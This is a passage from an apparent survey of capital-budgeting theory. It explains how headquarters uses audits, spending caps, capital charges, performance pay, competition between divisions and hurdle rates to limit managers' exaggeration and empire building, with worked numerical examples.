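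More expensive audits can lead to the odder rule of auditing mid-sized requests and approving the largest without an audit. This saves the cost of auditing the largest projects, but headquarters has to make the unaudited grants so big that a manager with a mid-sized project would not want one. As a result, it overspends on the largest projects. The rule cannot work for the managers in Harris and Raviv's model, who always want more capital and would all ask for the largest grant.

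Besides paying for audits, headquarters can make managers work for approval. *On the Value of Influence Activities for Capital Budgeting* (Laux, 2005) describes a rule under which headquarters approves a project only if the manager puts a set amount of work into promoting it, by preparing presentations and financial analyses. Suppose a manager would do up to ten weeks of tedious work to win a good project and up to four weeks to win a poor one. If approval takes six weeks of work, the manager will propose only good projects, even if the work itself is useless. This depends on Laux's assumption that managers enjoy a good project more than a poor one of the same size. The method is weakest against managers who care only about size, because they would work just as hard for either.

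### A spending account for many projects

Most divisions propose projects year after year, which gives headquarters another way to restrain them. *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) extends Harris and Raviv's approach to a division where projects arrive at random times and only the manager sees them arrive. Headquarters opens a spending account for the division and adds to it over time. The manager can pay for small projects from the account without approval. Headquarters audits projects above a certain size and pays for them in full if the audit confirms that they warrant that much money.

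The account works because spending today leaves the manager less to spend later. A manager who spends $3 million on a poor oven this year has $3 million less for a good one next year. If the manager gets the same private benefit from every dollar invested, and headquarters adds to the account fast enough to offset the manager's impatience, the manager gains nothing by buying the poor oven now. The manager is then willing to choose the projects that are best for the owners.

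Headquarters should audit any project above a certain size, even when the account could easily cover it. An audit costs the same for every project, but a larger withdrawal leaves less in the account for later investment, so above that size the audit costs less than the damage the withdrawal would do. Waiting until the money runs out, and auditing every project from then on, would be worse.

Malenko (2010), in *Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets*, an earlier version of this work, argues that headquarters should approve every expense itself if audits cost nothing. Malenko mentions an Indian textile plant whose manager needed approval for even minor spending from a superior who lived in the building next door. If audits are prohibitively expensive, headquarters should set a rigid budget and leave all the choices to the division.

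Between these extremes, investment depends on the division's recent history. After several projects in close succession, the account is low and the manager passes up investments with a positive NPV. After a period with few projects, the account is full and the manager makes some investments with a negative NPV. Headquarters can therefore tell little from a single project about whether the budget is too large or too small. The rule also assumes that all projects bring the manager the same private benefit per dollar. If managers enjoy running research more than warehouses, they will spend a shared account disproportionately on research, so headquarters should give each its own budget, as many companies do.

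### A cap without reliable probabilities

To set the best cap, limit or audit rate in these models, headquarters mostly needs to know how often each kind of project occurs. Hu and colleagues study what headquarters should do when it does not know these frequencies. It again chooses the rule that minimizes its regret, the difference between what it could have earned with full information and what it actually earns.

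In their model, headquarters has a budget of *K*, and the manager decides how much of it to invest. The manager cares about the project's profit, but also gets a private benefit from its size. Headquarters knows only the limits of what is possible:

- α is the largest net return on a dollar invested. If the best conceivable project brings in receipts worth $2 today for each dollar spent, α is 1.
- β is the most that owners can lose per dollar because of the manager's private benefit. If this benefit is worth at most 50 cents per dollar invested, β is 0.5. It never exceeds 1, because a project cannot lose more than the money put into it.

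Suppose headquarters caps investment at *k*. If the project is the best conceivable one, the owners would want to invest all of *K*, so the cap costs them α on each dollar it shuts out:

regret from too little investment = α × (*K* − *k*)

The opposite mistake is a bad project that the manager likes. With β at 0.5, the worst case is a project that returns only 50 cents per dollar, run by a manager who gets 50 cents of private benefit from each dollar invested. The manager breaks even on every dollar and may as well spend up to the cap. With β at 1, the project can be completely worthless and the manager still spends everything. The owners would have invested nothing, so

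regret from too much investment = β × *k*

Raising the cap shrinks one regret and enlarges the other, and the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

α × (*K* − *k*) = β × *k*, or *k* = α*K*/(α + β)

With a budget of $100 million and α of 1, the cap is about $67 million and the largest possible regret is $33 million if β is 0.5. If β is 1, both are $50 million.

Allowing only certain amounts below the cap does not reduce headquarters' largest regret, because in both worst cases the manager chooses the largest amount on offer. Letting the manager choose any amount up to the cap also does not increase it. The manager's private benefit never falls as the project grows, so a manager stops below the cap only where investing more would not help the owners either. A manager who invests too much costs the owners at most β per dollar. When the private benefit can be worth a dollar or more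 per dollar invested, a free choice has the same largest regret as a choice between nothing and the full cap. The better argument for freedom is that most projects are not the worst case, and a manager with a middling project can then choose an amount between nothing and the cap.

The cap rises with the project's potential, α. If α is 3 instead of 1, and β is 1, headquarters should allow $75 million. A higher cost of capital lowers the cap, because future receipts are worth less today and headquarters gives up less by refusing funds. A larger private benefit, β, also lowers the cap until β reaches 1. Beyond that, it has no further effect, because the manager is already willing to spend everything on a worthless project.

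The rule requires headquarters to know more than it first appears. Headquarters still needs α, the return on the best project imaginable, and a division that wants a higher cap has good reason to describe extraordinary possibilities. Minimizing the largest regret also ignores how likely the extremes are. Suppose α and β are both 1, and one project in five doubles its money while the others are worthless and have managers who would spend everything. The cap of $50 million then loses $30 million on average, and headquarters would do better to invest nothing. Someone who knew those odds would not use this rule, and even a rough idea of them should affect the decision. The rule makes most sense for unfamiliar technology, where headquarters would have to make up any odds.

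Unlike Harris and Raviv's initial limit, this cap allows no appeal until the next planning period. Some real budgets seem to be this rigid. Hu and colleagues cite work by Décaire and Sosyura, who found that managers who had exhausted their budgets stopped spending until the next reset, whatever opportunities came up. This is good evidence that companies use hard caps, but it doesn't show that companies gain by passing up those opportunities.

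### Paying managers to hold back

Headquarters can also pay the manager for leaving some of the budget unspent. In the model, the payment depends on how much the manager invests rather than on the results, which may come years later. It should be highest when the manager invests nothing and fall to zero at the cap. Any payment at the cap would be wasted, since headquarters could subtract the same sum from every payment without changing the manager's choice.

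When α and β are both 1 and the private benefit is worth at most a dollar per dollar invested, the manager gets about $20 million for investing nothing, $13 million for investing a third of the budget, and $6.5 million for investing half. Because investing more reduces the payment, a manager with a poor project has a reason not to expand it, but one with an excellent project still gives up the payment to invest more. Since the payments restrain spending on poor projects, headquarters can raise the cap from $50 million to about $65 million, and the largest possible regret falls from $50 million to $35 million.

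The payments cannot replace the cap. Headquarters can withhold a bonus but cannot fine the manager, so without a cap it would have to offer enormous sums to match the manager's pleasure in spending the whole budget. If the payments fall too steeply, managers of good projects also ask for less money.

The effect varies a lot with headquarters' starting limits. In the table, the budget is $100 million and all amounts are in millions of dollars.

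| α | Largest private benefit per dollar invested | Cap without payments | Cap with payments | Largest regret without payments | Largest regret with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | 67 | 79 | 33 | 21 |
| 1 | $1 | 50 | 65 | 50 | 35 |
| 1 | $2 or more | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.2 | $1 | 17 | 20 | 16.7 | 16 |

When the best project earns only 20 cents on the dollar, raising the cap gains little and payments hardly help. Payments do not help at all if the private benefit can be as large as the receipts from the best project, which are worth 1 + α per dollar invested. If α is 1, a manager who gets $2 of private benefit from each dollar invested in a worthless project gains a net $1 per dollar, and so does an unbiased manager whose project returns $2. Both will respond to any schedule of payments in the same way, so no schedule can restrain one without restraining the other.

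Payments also fail when the private benefit can reach $2 per dollar invested, however good the best project might be. The manager shares the owners' concern for profit and so counts each dollar lost on a worthless project against the private benefit. If that benefit is $2.50 per dollar, the manager still comes out $1.50 ahead, and headquarters would have to pay at least $1.50 to save $1. Tying the payment to the project's results as well would reduce the largest regret by at most a further ninth.

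Even where payments work in theory, a company may hesitate to use them. Few boards would want to explain why a manager received $20 million for not proposing a project. The payments might also attract managers with no projects to propose, a possibility the model leaves out.

The way managers are paid can make them want to invest too much. Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa (1986), in *Managerial Incentives and Capital Management*, study managers who worry about their careers. Nobody knows for certain how talented these managers are, but each investment reveals something about their talent. Suppose a success would raise what other firms offer a manager to $300,000 and a failure would lower it to $100,000. A cautious manager wants protection from failure, so the company guarantees $200,000 and matches outside offers after a success. The manager then gains from successes and loses nothing from failures,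 like the holder of a stock option, and wants to invest even when the project is bad for the owners. The company rations capital to counteract this. Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa find that rationing does strictly better than setting an internal price for capital and letting managers decide how much to take.

Managers can want larger divisions without enjoying size itself. If a company promotes managers for success and rarely punishes them for failure, they could make the same requests as empire builders, and headquarters would have reason to cap spending in both cases.

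### Keeping to the limit

Like hurdle rates, caps and audits depend on headquarters keeping to its rules. In the example with a limit of $65 million, an audit confirms that a project should get $100 million, but the rule allows only $95 million. Once the audit is over, headquarters would gain by adding the remaining $5 million. But if managers know that it will always do so, they have more reason to exaggerate, and headquarters has to audit 35 percent of large requests instead of 32 percent.

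Audits are hard to keep up for a related reason. If the threat of an audit stops managers from exaggerating, headquarters finds only honest requests and has reason to skip the next audit to save money. Once managers notice, they start to exaggerate again. A company may find it easier to continue audits that seem pointless individually if it has a separate audit department with its own staff and schedule.

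Headquarters also has fewer workable rules to choose from when it can't fully commit to them. Halac and Yared's rule of auditing only middling requests requires headquarters to knowingly let the largest projects overspend. If headquarters can change the permitted amounts after the manager has chosen whether to ask for an audit, it will cut these grants, and the rule no longer works. The best rule is then always a threshold with an escape clause, provided that auditing is worthwhile. This may help explain why that simpler rule is so common. In the surveys of capital budgeting that Halac and Yared cite, division managers have a budget limit and can apply for more if they document the need.

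*Moral Hazard in Corporate Investment* compares a fixed budget with two other rules, funding every project with a positive NPV and using a high hurdle rate, in a company where managers shirk. Both the fixed budget and the hurdle rate set stricter standards than the NPV rule to make managers work harder. Under a fixed budget, however, the company must pay to raise more capital before it can invest more, which makes relaxing the limit less attractive.

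If headquarters refuses the food company's packing line under the 13 percent hurdle but has the cash at hand, it can change its mind the next day and gain the $200,000 NPV. But if it has set a fixed budget and spent all of it, and raising the $10 million for the line would cost 3 percent in fees, the $300,000 in fees would exceed the gain. The division then knows that headquarters has no reason to reconsider.

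This protection covers only projects near the margin. If the budget had run out before covering the delivery vans, headquarters would have paid the fees and bought them anyway, because their NPV is $600,000. Companies with plenty of spare cash may be the most tempted to overspend, and they can reopen their budgets without paying any fees. Their fixed budgets are therefore no firmer than a hurdle rate unless they first pay the cash out to their owners.

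If headquarters expects to reopen the budget, it should make the budget smaller from the start. Malenko finds that when headquarters and the manager can renegotiate the size of the spending account, the best account is smaller than if they could not. This result still requires headquarters to commit to its audits.

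## How pay, capital charges and competition between divisions reduce the need to ration

In most of the models so far, the manager's pay does not depend on how the project turns out, so a false forecast carries no penalty. But a company usually learns a division's total profit eventually. If it ties the manager's pay to that profit, it may be able to fund good projects that a hurdle rate or a cap would exclude.

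### Pay that depends on results

Bernardo, Cai and Luo (2001), in *Capital budgeting and compensation with asymmetric information and moral hazard*, study managers who overstate the quality of their projects and prefer to avoid the work that makes a project succeed. Under the best arrangement, managers of better projects get more performance pay and less fixed salary. A manager who claims to have a good project in order to get more capital therefore gives up some fixed salary for pay that depends on how the project performs.

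Suppose a good project deserves $100 million and a mediocre one $60 million, and the manager values running the larger division as much as an extra $200,000 of pay. A manager who reports a mediocre project gets $60 million for the division and a salary of $500,000. One who reports a good project gets $100 million for the division, a salary of $180,000, and a $400,000 bonus if the project meets its target. Good projects meet the target 80 percent of the time and mediocre ones 20 percent. The table shows what each report is worth to the manager on average, including the value of running the larger division.

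| | Reports a mediocre project | Reports a good project |
|---|---|---|
| Has a mediocre project | $500,000 | $460,000 |
| Has a good project | $500,000 | $700,000 |

Both managers report honestly, and headquarters funds both projects in full without an audit. Headquarters could not achieve this just by cutting the salary of anyone who asks for $100 million, because a cut of $240,000 would deter the true claim as well as the false one.

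The contract works because good projects meet the target much more often than mediocre ones. If mediocre projects met it 60 percent of the time, their managers would gain by claiming they were good. To prevent that without raising average pay, headquarters would need a bonus of at least $1 million and a salary of minus $300,000. Since a salary can't be negative, headquarters would have to pay managers of good projects more or return to rationing by making the two grants closer in size.

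Bernardo and colleagues find that the firm always invests less than a simple NPV rule recommends, so some rationing remains. Some also remains in Dutta and Reichelstein's model, where managers do not particularly want a larger division but can meet a cash target with less work if the project is good. How much remains depends on the share of the division's cash that managers must receive to work hard.

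Let *y* be the present value of a one-year project's receipts and *s* the manager's share, and let *F* and *f* now describe receipts instead of costs. Headquarters funds the project only if

NPV ≥ *s* × (1 − *F*(*y*))/*f*(*y*)

For a project that costs $100 million and whose receipts are equally likely to be worth anything from $80 million to $120 million, the fraction on the right is $120 million minus *y*. At a 10 percent cost of capital, the rule gives these results:

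| Manager's share | Lowest receipts funded (present value) | Hurdle rate | Chance of refusing a worthwhile project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $110 million | 21% | 25% |
| 10% | $101.8 million | 12% | 4.5% |
| 1% | $100.2 million | 10.2% | 0.5% |

If managers keep 100 percent of what a project brings in, headquarters rations about as severely as it does when managers pad costs. But few division managers are likely to keep even 10 percent of what a $100 million project brings in. At more plausible shares, this model explains little of the three-point premium that large firms report, unless their managers' private information covers a much wider range of outcomes.

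*Capital Budgeting in Multi-Division Firms* (2002) extends the model of Bernardo and colleagues to two divisions, where each manager may know something about the other's project and be able to help with it. Each manager's share of profit then rises with the quality of both projects, and the firm underinvests less in one project when the other is good. In the version published in 2004, a manager who claims higher project quality again receives more performance pay and a lower salary. According to the 2001 paper, comparisons between companies can mislead. If firms give performance pay to managers who already have good projects, such pay will be associated with high value even if it did nothing to raise it.

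### Charging divisions for capital

A bonus based on ordinary profit makes a manager want any project that earns more than nothing. Residual income corrects for this by subtracting a charge for the capital that the division uses:

residual income = accounting profit − charge rate × book value of capital

Book value is what the division paid for its assets minus the depreciation so far. Dutta and Reichelstein find that the charge rate should equal the hurdle rate rather than the cost of capital, so that a manager who maximizes residual income turns down the same projects that headquarters would.

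Say the hurdle rate is 12 percent and the bakery can buy ovens that cost $10 million, last two years and bring in the same amount each year. Only the manager knows whether that amount is $6 million or $5.85 million. The ovens return about 13.1 percent in the first case and 11.1 percent in the second. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Book value at the start | 10.000 | 5.283 |
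| Capital charge at 12 percent | 1.200 | 0.634 |
| Depreciation | 4.717 | 5.283 |
| Charge plus depreciation | 5.917 | 5.917 |
| Residual income if receipts are 6.00 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Residual income if receipts are 5.85 | −0.067 | −0.067 |

A manager whose bonus is a share of residual income buys the ovens in the first case and not in the second. Headquarters doesn't need a forecast, so the manager has nothing to overstate. But headquarters still gives up the weaker ovens, even though they have an NPV of about $153,000 at the 10 percent cost of capital. The charge lets headquarters delegate the decision without lowering the hurdle rate. How much rationing remains depends on the manager's share, as in the previous table.

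Dutta and Reichelstein's unusual depreciation schedule spreads the cost over the years in proportion to the receipts, so a project that clears the hurdle raises the bonus in every year, and one that falls short lowers it in every year. Under straight-line depreciation, the ovens would cost the division $6.2 million in the first year and $5.6 million in the second. Even the better ovens would then show a $200,000 loss in the first year, and a manager who expected to change jobs by the second would refuse them. Headquarters could offset this by adjusting the charge rate, but the rate would then depend on how the bonus varies from year to year and could even be negative.

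Capital charges do much less to prevent padding. Dutta and Reichelstein assume that headquarters can see what the project costs. If it can't, a manager who pads the price of the ovens by $200,000 adds about $118,000 a year to the division's costs. A manager who receives 5 percent of residual income then loses about $5,900 a year, or roughly $10,000 in present value. The charge therefore prevents padding only if the manager values slack at less than about 5 cents on the dollar.

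Baldenius (2003) adds empire benefits to this line of work, and these call for a higher capital charge. For example, if a manager gets 5 percent of residual income and enjoys each dollar of capital as much as a tenth of a cent of pay per year, the enjoyment is worth as much to the manager as two percentage points of extra return. Headquarters can offset it by charging 14 percent instead of 12, and the manager then buys exactly the projects that return at least 12 percent. If the manager's share were 1 percent, the charge would have to be 22 percent. Headquarters also has to know how much the manager enjoys running a larger division, because a charge that restrains an empire builder will make a manager who doesn't care about size refuse good projects.

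Cautious managers need a lower capital charge, even though their caution raises the hurdle rate. They already demand extra return for risk, so a charge at the full hurdle rate would count that risk twice. Dutta and Reichelstein find that the right charge for these managers is below the hurdle rate and sometimes below the cost of capital. A low charge therefore doesn't prove that a company is lax about investment.

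Taggart's *Capital Allocation in Multidivision Firms* compares charging divisions a price for capital with giving them a fixed allocation. A price works better when managers know things that are costly to explain to headquarters. A fixed allocation works better when managers do not feel the full consequences of their investments for the firm. Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa describe an example of the second case, in which managers gain from successes but are protected from failures. Taggart argues that many firms use a mixture of the two methods.

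### Competition for a fixed budget

Stein (1995), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, argues that headquarters can add value even when it cannot raise more money than its divisions could raise alone. It does this by "winner-picking", or moving funds from one project to another, which it has both the authority and the incentive to do. In the earlier example, the warehouse, vans, ovens and packing line earn NPVs of 9, 6, 4 and 2 cents per dollar. If each raised $7.5 million separately and went ahead at three-quarters of its planned size, the four would create about $1.58 million in NPV. Headquarters can put the same $30 million into the best three at full size and create $1.9 million.

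A chief executive who is an empire builder may still direct capital to the best divisions. Such an executive would like a larger budget but, once the total is fixed, has no obvious reason to prefer the weaker divisions. *The dark side of internal capital markets*, by Scharfstein and Stein, makes this point and then attributes the problem to division managers. They can spend their time lobbying, and a chief executive may find it easier to buy them off with capital than with cash. Managers of weak divisions give up less output when they lobby, so they lobby the most and end up with too much capital. A survey of chief financial officers by Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes (2024) suggests that top managers know about such problems and design their budgeting with them in mind.

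The published version of Stein's paper (1997) suggests that winner-picking may work better when headquarters oversees a small and focused set of projects. One reason is that headquarters can rank similar projects without knowing exactly what each is worth. If it overestimates the return on every bakery project by five points, it still ranks them correctly against each other, but it may wrongly prefer them to trucking projects.

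In Stein's model, headquarters can judge projects partly for itself. When it has to rely on divisions' reports, competition can still help if the winner has to pay for the capital it wins. Dutta and Reichelstein consider two divisions competing for enough money to fund only one project. Each reports its project's return. If the divisions are otherwise alike, the one with the higher report wins, and headquarters sets its capital charge at the loser's reported return or the usual hurdle rate, whichever is higher. If the bakery's project returns 18 percent and the frozen-food division's returns 15 percent, the bakery wins and pays a charge of 15 percent. Claiming 25 percent would not help it. If frozen food claimed 20 percent, it would win but pay 18 percent on a project that earns 15, which would reduce its manager's bonus every year.

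The same kind of auction discourages divisions from padding their costs. In this version, several divisions each propose a plant like the one in the earlier example, with receipts worth $120 million and a cost anywhere from $80 million to $120 million, but the company can build only one. The division that reports the lowest cost wins, and headquarters pays it the second-lowest reported cost or the usual cutoff of $100 million, whichever is less. The table gives averages in millions of dollars, assuming the costs are independent and the divisions do not collude.

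| Divisions | Chance that a plant gets built | Slack per plant built | Headquarters' gain with the cutoff | Headquarters' gain without the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 8.9 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 3.6 | 32.7 | 32.7 |

With ten divisions, the cutoff adds only about $4,000 to headquarters' gain, because at least one division nearly always has a cost well below 100. A company in this position can drop its strict cutoff, but it should not restrict funds just to make divisions compete. If it could raise enough money for all ten plants, a separate cutoff of 100 for each division would earn it 100 on average, about three times as much as the auction.

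Headquarters should not always treat competing divisions equally. In Dutta and Reichelstein's model, it handicaps a division whose prospects are harder to judge or whose manager needs a larger share of the cash to work hard. *A Theory of Socialistic Internal Capital Markets*, by Bernardo, Luo and Wang, gives a reason to favor the weaker division. This sometimes means funding the worse project, but it pushes the stronger division's manager to set and meet more ambitious cash targets. If this theory is right, money flowing to weak divisions does not by itself show that lobbying has worked.

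### When headquarters can neither pay nor charge

In *Mechanisms without transfers for fully biased agents*, Kattwinkel, Niemeyer and colleagues (2022) model two departments that divide a fixed budget based on their reports, with no pay or capital charges to influence what they report. Each department wants as much of the budget as possible, whatever the money earns. As with Liu's managers, honest reports are possible only if a department expects the same share whatever it says, so good news about the bakery cannot raise the amount the bakery expects to get. Kattwinkel and colleagues conclude that consulting the departments is worthwhile only if one department's information bears on the other's returns.

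The best use of the budget may depend on what both divisions know. For example, the bakery might know whether customers will want bread or cake next year, while the café division knows whether its new premises suit bread or cake. If the two match, the cafés would earn $1 million more from the budget than the bakery would. If they don't, the bakery would earn $1 million more. All four combinations are equally likely. Headquarters asks both divisions and gives the money to the cafés if their answers match and to the bakery if they don't. Each division has a 50 percent chance of winning whatever it says, so neither gains by lying, and headquarters earns $500,000 more on average than if it always backed the same division.

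Even this fails if cafés suited to bread are slightly more common in years when customers want cake. A café manager with such premises would guess that the bakery will answer "cake" and would claim to be suited to cake too. With any such correlation, however small, headquarters in this example can do no better than ignore both reports. When headquarters can use payments, correlation helps it instead. Crémer and McLean showed in the 1980s that payments can exploit correlated information so well that the informed parties keep no rent.

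Even if headquarters can withhold the money, consulting divisions whose information is independent, however many there are, helps only if the value of funding one depends on what another knows. This is probably not true of divisions in unrelated businesses, so headquarters has little reason to make their forecasts compete unless it can check the forecasts or tie pay to the results.

### Partly random grants when exaggeration is costly

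Exaggeration also becomes less attractive if it takes work. Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, study claimants who can inflate a signal of their merit, where bigger lies take more effort. They find that allocating partly at random among mid-ranked claimants is often best.

Suppose many divisions have projects with quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and headquarters has enough money for half of them. Raising a score by one point takes effort worth a twentieth of a grant's value to the division, so a division will inflate its score by up to 20 points to win. If headquarters uses a strict cutoff, it has to set it at 70, because every division with a true score of 50 or more will reach that level. The best half of the divisions get the money, but those with true scores between 50 and 70 spend effort equal to a fifth of the value of all the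 grants.

Headquarters could instead fund every division scoring above 60 and none scoring below 40, with the chance of a grant rising steadily from zero to 100 percent in between. Each extra point in that range then raises the chance by five percentage points, which exactly offsets what the division loses by adding it, so no division gains by inflating its score. The average quality of funded projects falls only from 75 to about 74.7.

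With one grant and a great many claimants, Li and Qiu's best rule comes close to giving the grant to the claimant with the highest score. They still find a lasting benefit from some randomness among the top claimants, who are almost equally deserving and would otherwise spend heavily to outdo each other.

These results depend on what headquarters cares about. Li and Qiu's allocator is a social planner who counts the claimants' wasted effort as a loss. A company should do the same if its staff spend paid hours polishing proposals, but it has less reason to randomize if the effort costs it nothing. Under Laux's rule, headquarters even uses such effort to keep poor projects out, by approving only projects that managers have promoted.

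### What competition does to managers' incentives

Winner-picking, in which headquarters moves cash between divisions to fund the better projects, can weaken managers' incentive to earn that cash. In Gautier and Heider's *The benefit and cost of winner-picking*, a manager with strong future projects expects headquarters to fund them even if the division earns little this year, and so works less hard. Headquarters can offset this with stronger bonuses, but the extra pay uses up part of the gain from funding better projects.

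Inderst and Klein (2007), in *Innovation, endogenous overinvestment, and incentive pay*, find that creating new investment opportunities conflicts with reporting honestly on them. A company that wants new ideas has to reward managers when their projects go ahead, but the reward also makes them eager to push weak projects. Competition for a limited budget worsens this bias because it lowers the chance that a good idea gets funded, so the reward for each funded project has to be larger. Inderst and Klein recommend steeper performance pay for managers of riskier and less profitable divisions, whereas Bernardo and colleagues give more performance pay to managers with better projects. They address different problems, since Bernardo and colleagues start with an existing project, while Inderst and Klein's managers first have to find one.

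## How rationing changes the search for projects and their later stages

The models so far mostly start with a manager who already has a project. For the plant that costs anywhere from $80 million to $120 million, the best cutoff of $100 million leaves the manager $5 million of slack on average. Suppose the manager first has to find the plant, and finds the search as unpleasant as giving up $6 million of slack. With a $100 million cutoff, the manager doesn't look, and headquarters earns nothing instead of $10 million. Raising the cutoff to about $102 million makes the search just worthwhile, and headquarters earns $9.9 million. If the search is as unpleasant as giving up $10 million of slack, the cutoff has to rise to about $108 million, and headquarters earns $8.3 million.

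### Slack as a reward for search

Headquarters may not keep to the higher cutoff, because once the manager has found a plant, headquarters would earn more by going back to $100 million. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side puts in effort and the other ignores that effort when the two later settle terms. Arya and colleagues think it is common in capital budgeting, because a company is unlikely to tell a new manager exactly how it will ration money in every future year.

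In the main example, a project brings in $100 million and costs $30 million, $50 million or $90 million. A manager who searches hard has an 80 percent chance of finding the cheapest version and a 10 percent chance of each of the others. One who doesn't search has an 80 percent chance of ending up with the most expensive version. The manager's salary is fixed, and searching costs the manager the equivalent of $10 million of slack. Headquarters chooses in advance what it will be able to learn about the project's cost and whether it will learn this before or after the project is built.

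| What headquarters learns | When | Does the manager search? | Headquarters' gain | Manager's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact cost | Before or after | No | 20 | 0 |
| Only whether the cost is 90 | Before | Sometimes | 24 | 1.4 |
| Only whether the cost is 90 | After | Yes | 46 | 6 |
| Nothing | Before | Rarely | 10 | 2.4 |
| Nothing | After | Yes | 10 | 42 |

If headquarters knows exactly what a project costs, it pays only that amount, so the manager gains nothing from finding a good project and doesn't search. Vague information that comes late works much better. By then the project exists and headquarters can't threaten to cancel it, so it pays 50 whenever the cost is 30 or 50. The manager keeps 20 if the cost is 30, which makes the search worthwhile. If the same vague information came early, headquarters would be tempted to offer only 30, since a manager who has searched will probably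 accept.

This is an unusual defense of accounting reports that are slow and lump costs together, and it depends on headquarters being unable to commit in advance. If it could, it would want to know the exact cost. It could then promise about 14 of slack for a project that costs 30, and none otherwise, and would earn about 51.

Detailed budget requests can do the same damage as detailed monitoring. In another of their examples, a project costs 40, 75 or 91, and headquarters has to rely on the manager's report of the cost. If the manager must submit an exact figure, headquarters funds only projects reported at 40. The manager then keeps nothing and doesn't search, and headquarters earns 10. If the budget form allows only "low" or "high", headquarters has to pay 75 for any project reported as low. The manager searches because he keeps 35 when the project costs 40, and headquarters earns about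 17.

In these examples, the manager searches because finding a better project brings more slack. Slack that came regardless of what the manager found would not motivate the search. This differs from an older argument by Cyert and March, in which spare resources let people experiment.

### Hurdle rates for projects that managers develop

A manager can also improve a project before proposing it, for example by testing a recipe or signing up customers. Dutta and Fan (2009), in *Hurdle Rates and Project Development Efforts*, find that when headquarters can't observe this work directly, the best hurdle rate is always lower than it would be if headquarters could, and can even be below the cost of capital.

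Suppose a project's NPV is equally likely to be anything from −$10 million to $10 million. The manager can move this whole range upward by developing the project. The manager's personal cost rises with the square of the improvement and is $375,000 for an improvement of $5 million. Headquarters sets a minimum NPV, and the manager goes ahead with any project that reaches it and receives a bonus of 20 percent of the NPV above that minimum.

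| Minimum NPV | Improvement from development | Chance the project goes ahead | Headquarters' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.75 | 56% | 3.9 |
| 0 | 5 | 75% | 4.5 |
| −2.5 | 6.25 | 94% | 4.7 |

The manager benefits from developing a project only if it goes ahead. A lower minimum makes that more likely, so the manager does more development. In the bottom row, headquarters loses money on a few projects, but the improvement in the others makes up for the loss.

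The hold-up problem appears here too. After the manager has improved the project by $6.25 million, headquarters would gain by raising the minimum to about $2.7 million. A manager who expects this will do less work. Dutta and Fan, in *Incentives for Innovation and Delegated versus Centralized Capital Budgeting*, argue that headquarters can avoid the problem by letting the division decide and setting a low capital charge in advance. In their model, this always leads to more innovation than when headquarters makes the decision. If headquarters keeps the decision, it may also investigate the project, and if it discovers the true return, it takes the whole gain.

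Dutta and Fan expect companies to delegate larger projects, because a given improvement in the rate of return is worth more on a larger investment. Harris and Raviv's model of empire building implies the opposite, that companies should audit requests for larger sums. To choose between these approaches, a company would need to know whether its managers are more likely to neglect development or to exaggerate. Dutta and Fan cite a study of Italian manufacturers in which delegation encouraged "soft" research and development. The study supports their view of managers' incentives, but it doesn't show that a lower hurdle rate has the same effect.

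The reduction in the hurdle rate varies by company. Dutta and Fan find that the best rate is lowest for companies with opportunities of middling quality. A likely reason is that very good projects would clear almost any hurdle and very poor ones almost none, so a lower rate does little to change the manager's chance of approval in either case.

Bernardo, Cai and Luo (2009), in *Motivating Entrepreneurial Activity in a Firm*, also study managers who have to create their opportunities. They find that the best policy is to underinvest in weak projects and give their managers weak performance pay, while overinvesting in strong projects and giving their managers strong performance pay. A manager who creates a strong project is therefore rewarded with both capital and pay.

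Weak rewards can also make a search too narrow. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), a researcher personally pays for each new approach but receives only part of the gain from a solution, so the researcher adds approaches too slowly. A larger share of the gain leads to a broader search and, on average, earlier success. Similarly, a division that expects a tight budget might try one familiar design when the company would want it to try five.

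### When a high hurdle makes managers learn more

Chen and Jiang (2004) reach the opposite conclusion about the hurdle rate in *Positive hurdle rates without asymmetric information*. In their model, headquarters and the manager always know the same things about a project. Headquarters still commits to a hurdle rate above the cost of capital because this gives the manager more reason to investigate.

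For example, suppose a new product is equally likely to have an NPV of $10 million or −$6 million, for an average of $2 million. A market study has a 90% chance of revealing which NPV is correct and a 10% chance of being inconclusive. The manager receives a tenth of any profit or loss, and the study takes work that the manager values at $400,000.

Under the NPV rule, headquarters funds the product without a study, because its average NPV is positive. A study would raise the manager's average share from $200,000 to $470,000, but that $270,000 gain isn't worth $400,000 of work. If headquarters instead requires an expected NPV of at least $3 million, the manager gets nothing without a study and an average of $450,000 with one, so the manager does the study. The average NPV, before the manager's share, rises from $2 million to $4.5 million. But headquarters must refuse the product when the study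 is inconclusive, even though its expected NPV is still $2 million.

The hurdle has this effect because headquarters would otherwise have approved the product without a study. If the bad outcome were −$12 million, the average NPV would be negative, and the manager would need a study even under the NPV rule. A high hurdle is therefore most useful for proposals that look good enough to approve unexamined. It does more harm when the manager's main job is to make the project better, as in Dutta and Fan's model. (A high hurdle may also help a company bargain with outside sellers, according to *Project Development with Delegated Bargaining* (2024).)

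Headquarters could pay staff to investigate projects carefully instead of refusing good ones. Keppo and Li (2025), in *Three Tiers and Thresholds*, study junior staff at investment firms who investigate possible deals and recommend whether to invest. A bonus paid only for successful investments would encourage them to recommend everything. The best contract also rewards them for advising against a deal that turns out badly. When good and bad deals are equally likely and their returns mirror each other, the firm needs only a single bonus, paid when staff recommend a deal that does very well or reject one that does very badly.

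An investment firm can often see how a company it turned down later performed, but a food company will rarely learn how an unbuilt packing line would have performed. Keppo and Li find that a firm loses very little without this information, so a bonus may still be a practical alternative to a high hurdle rate.

### Effort after the money arrives

Managers also work on a project after headquarters funds it, and capital can make this work more or less productive. *Project Evaluation and Control in Decentralized Firms* finds that rationing is sure to be best only if capital and effort are substitutes, meaning that more of one makes the other less productive. If they are complements, each making the other more productive, some leniency can be best.

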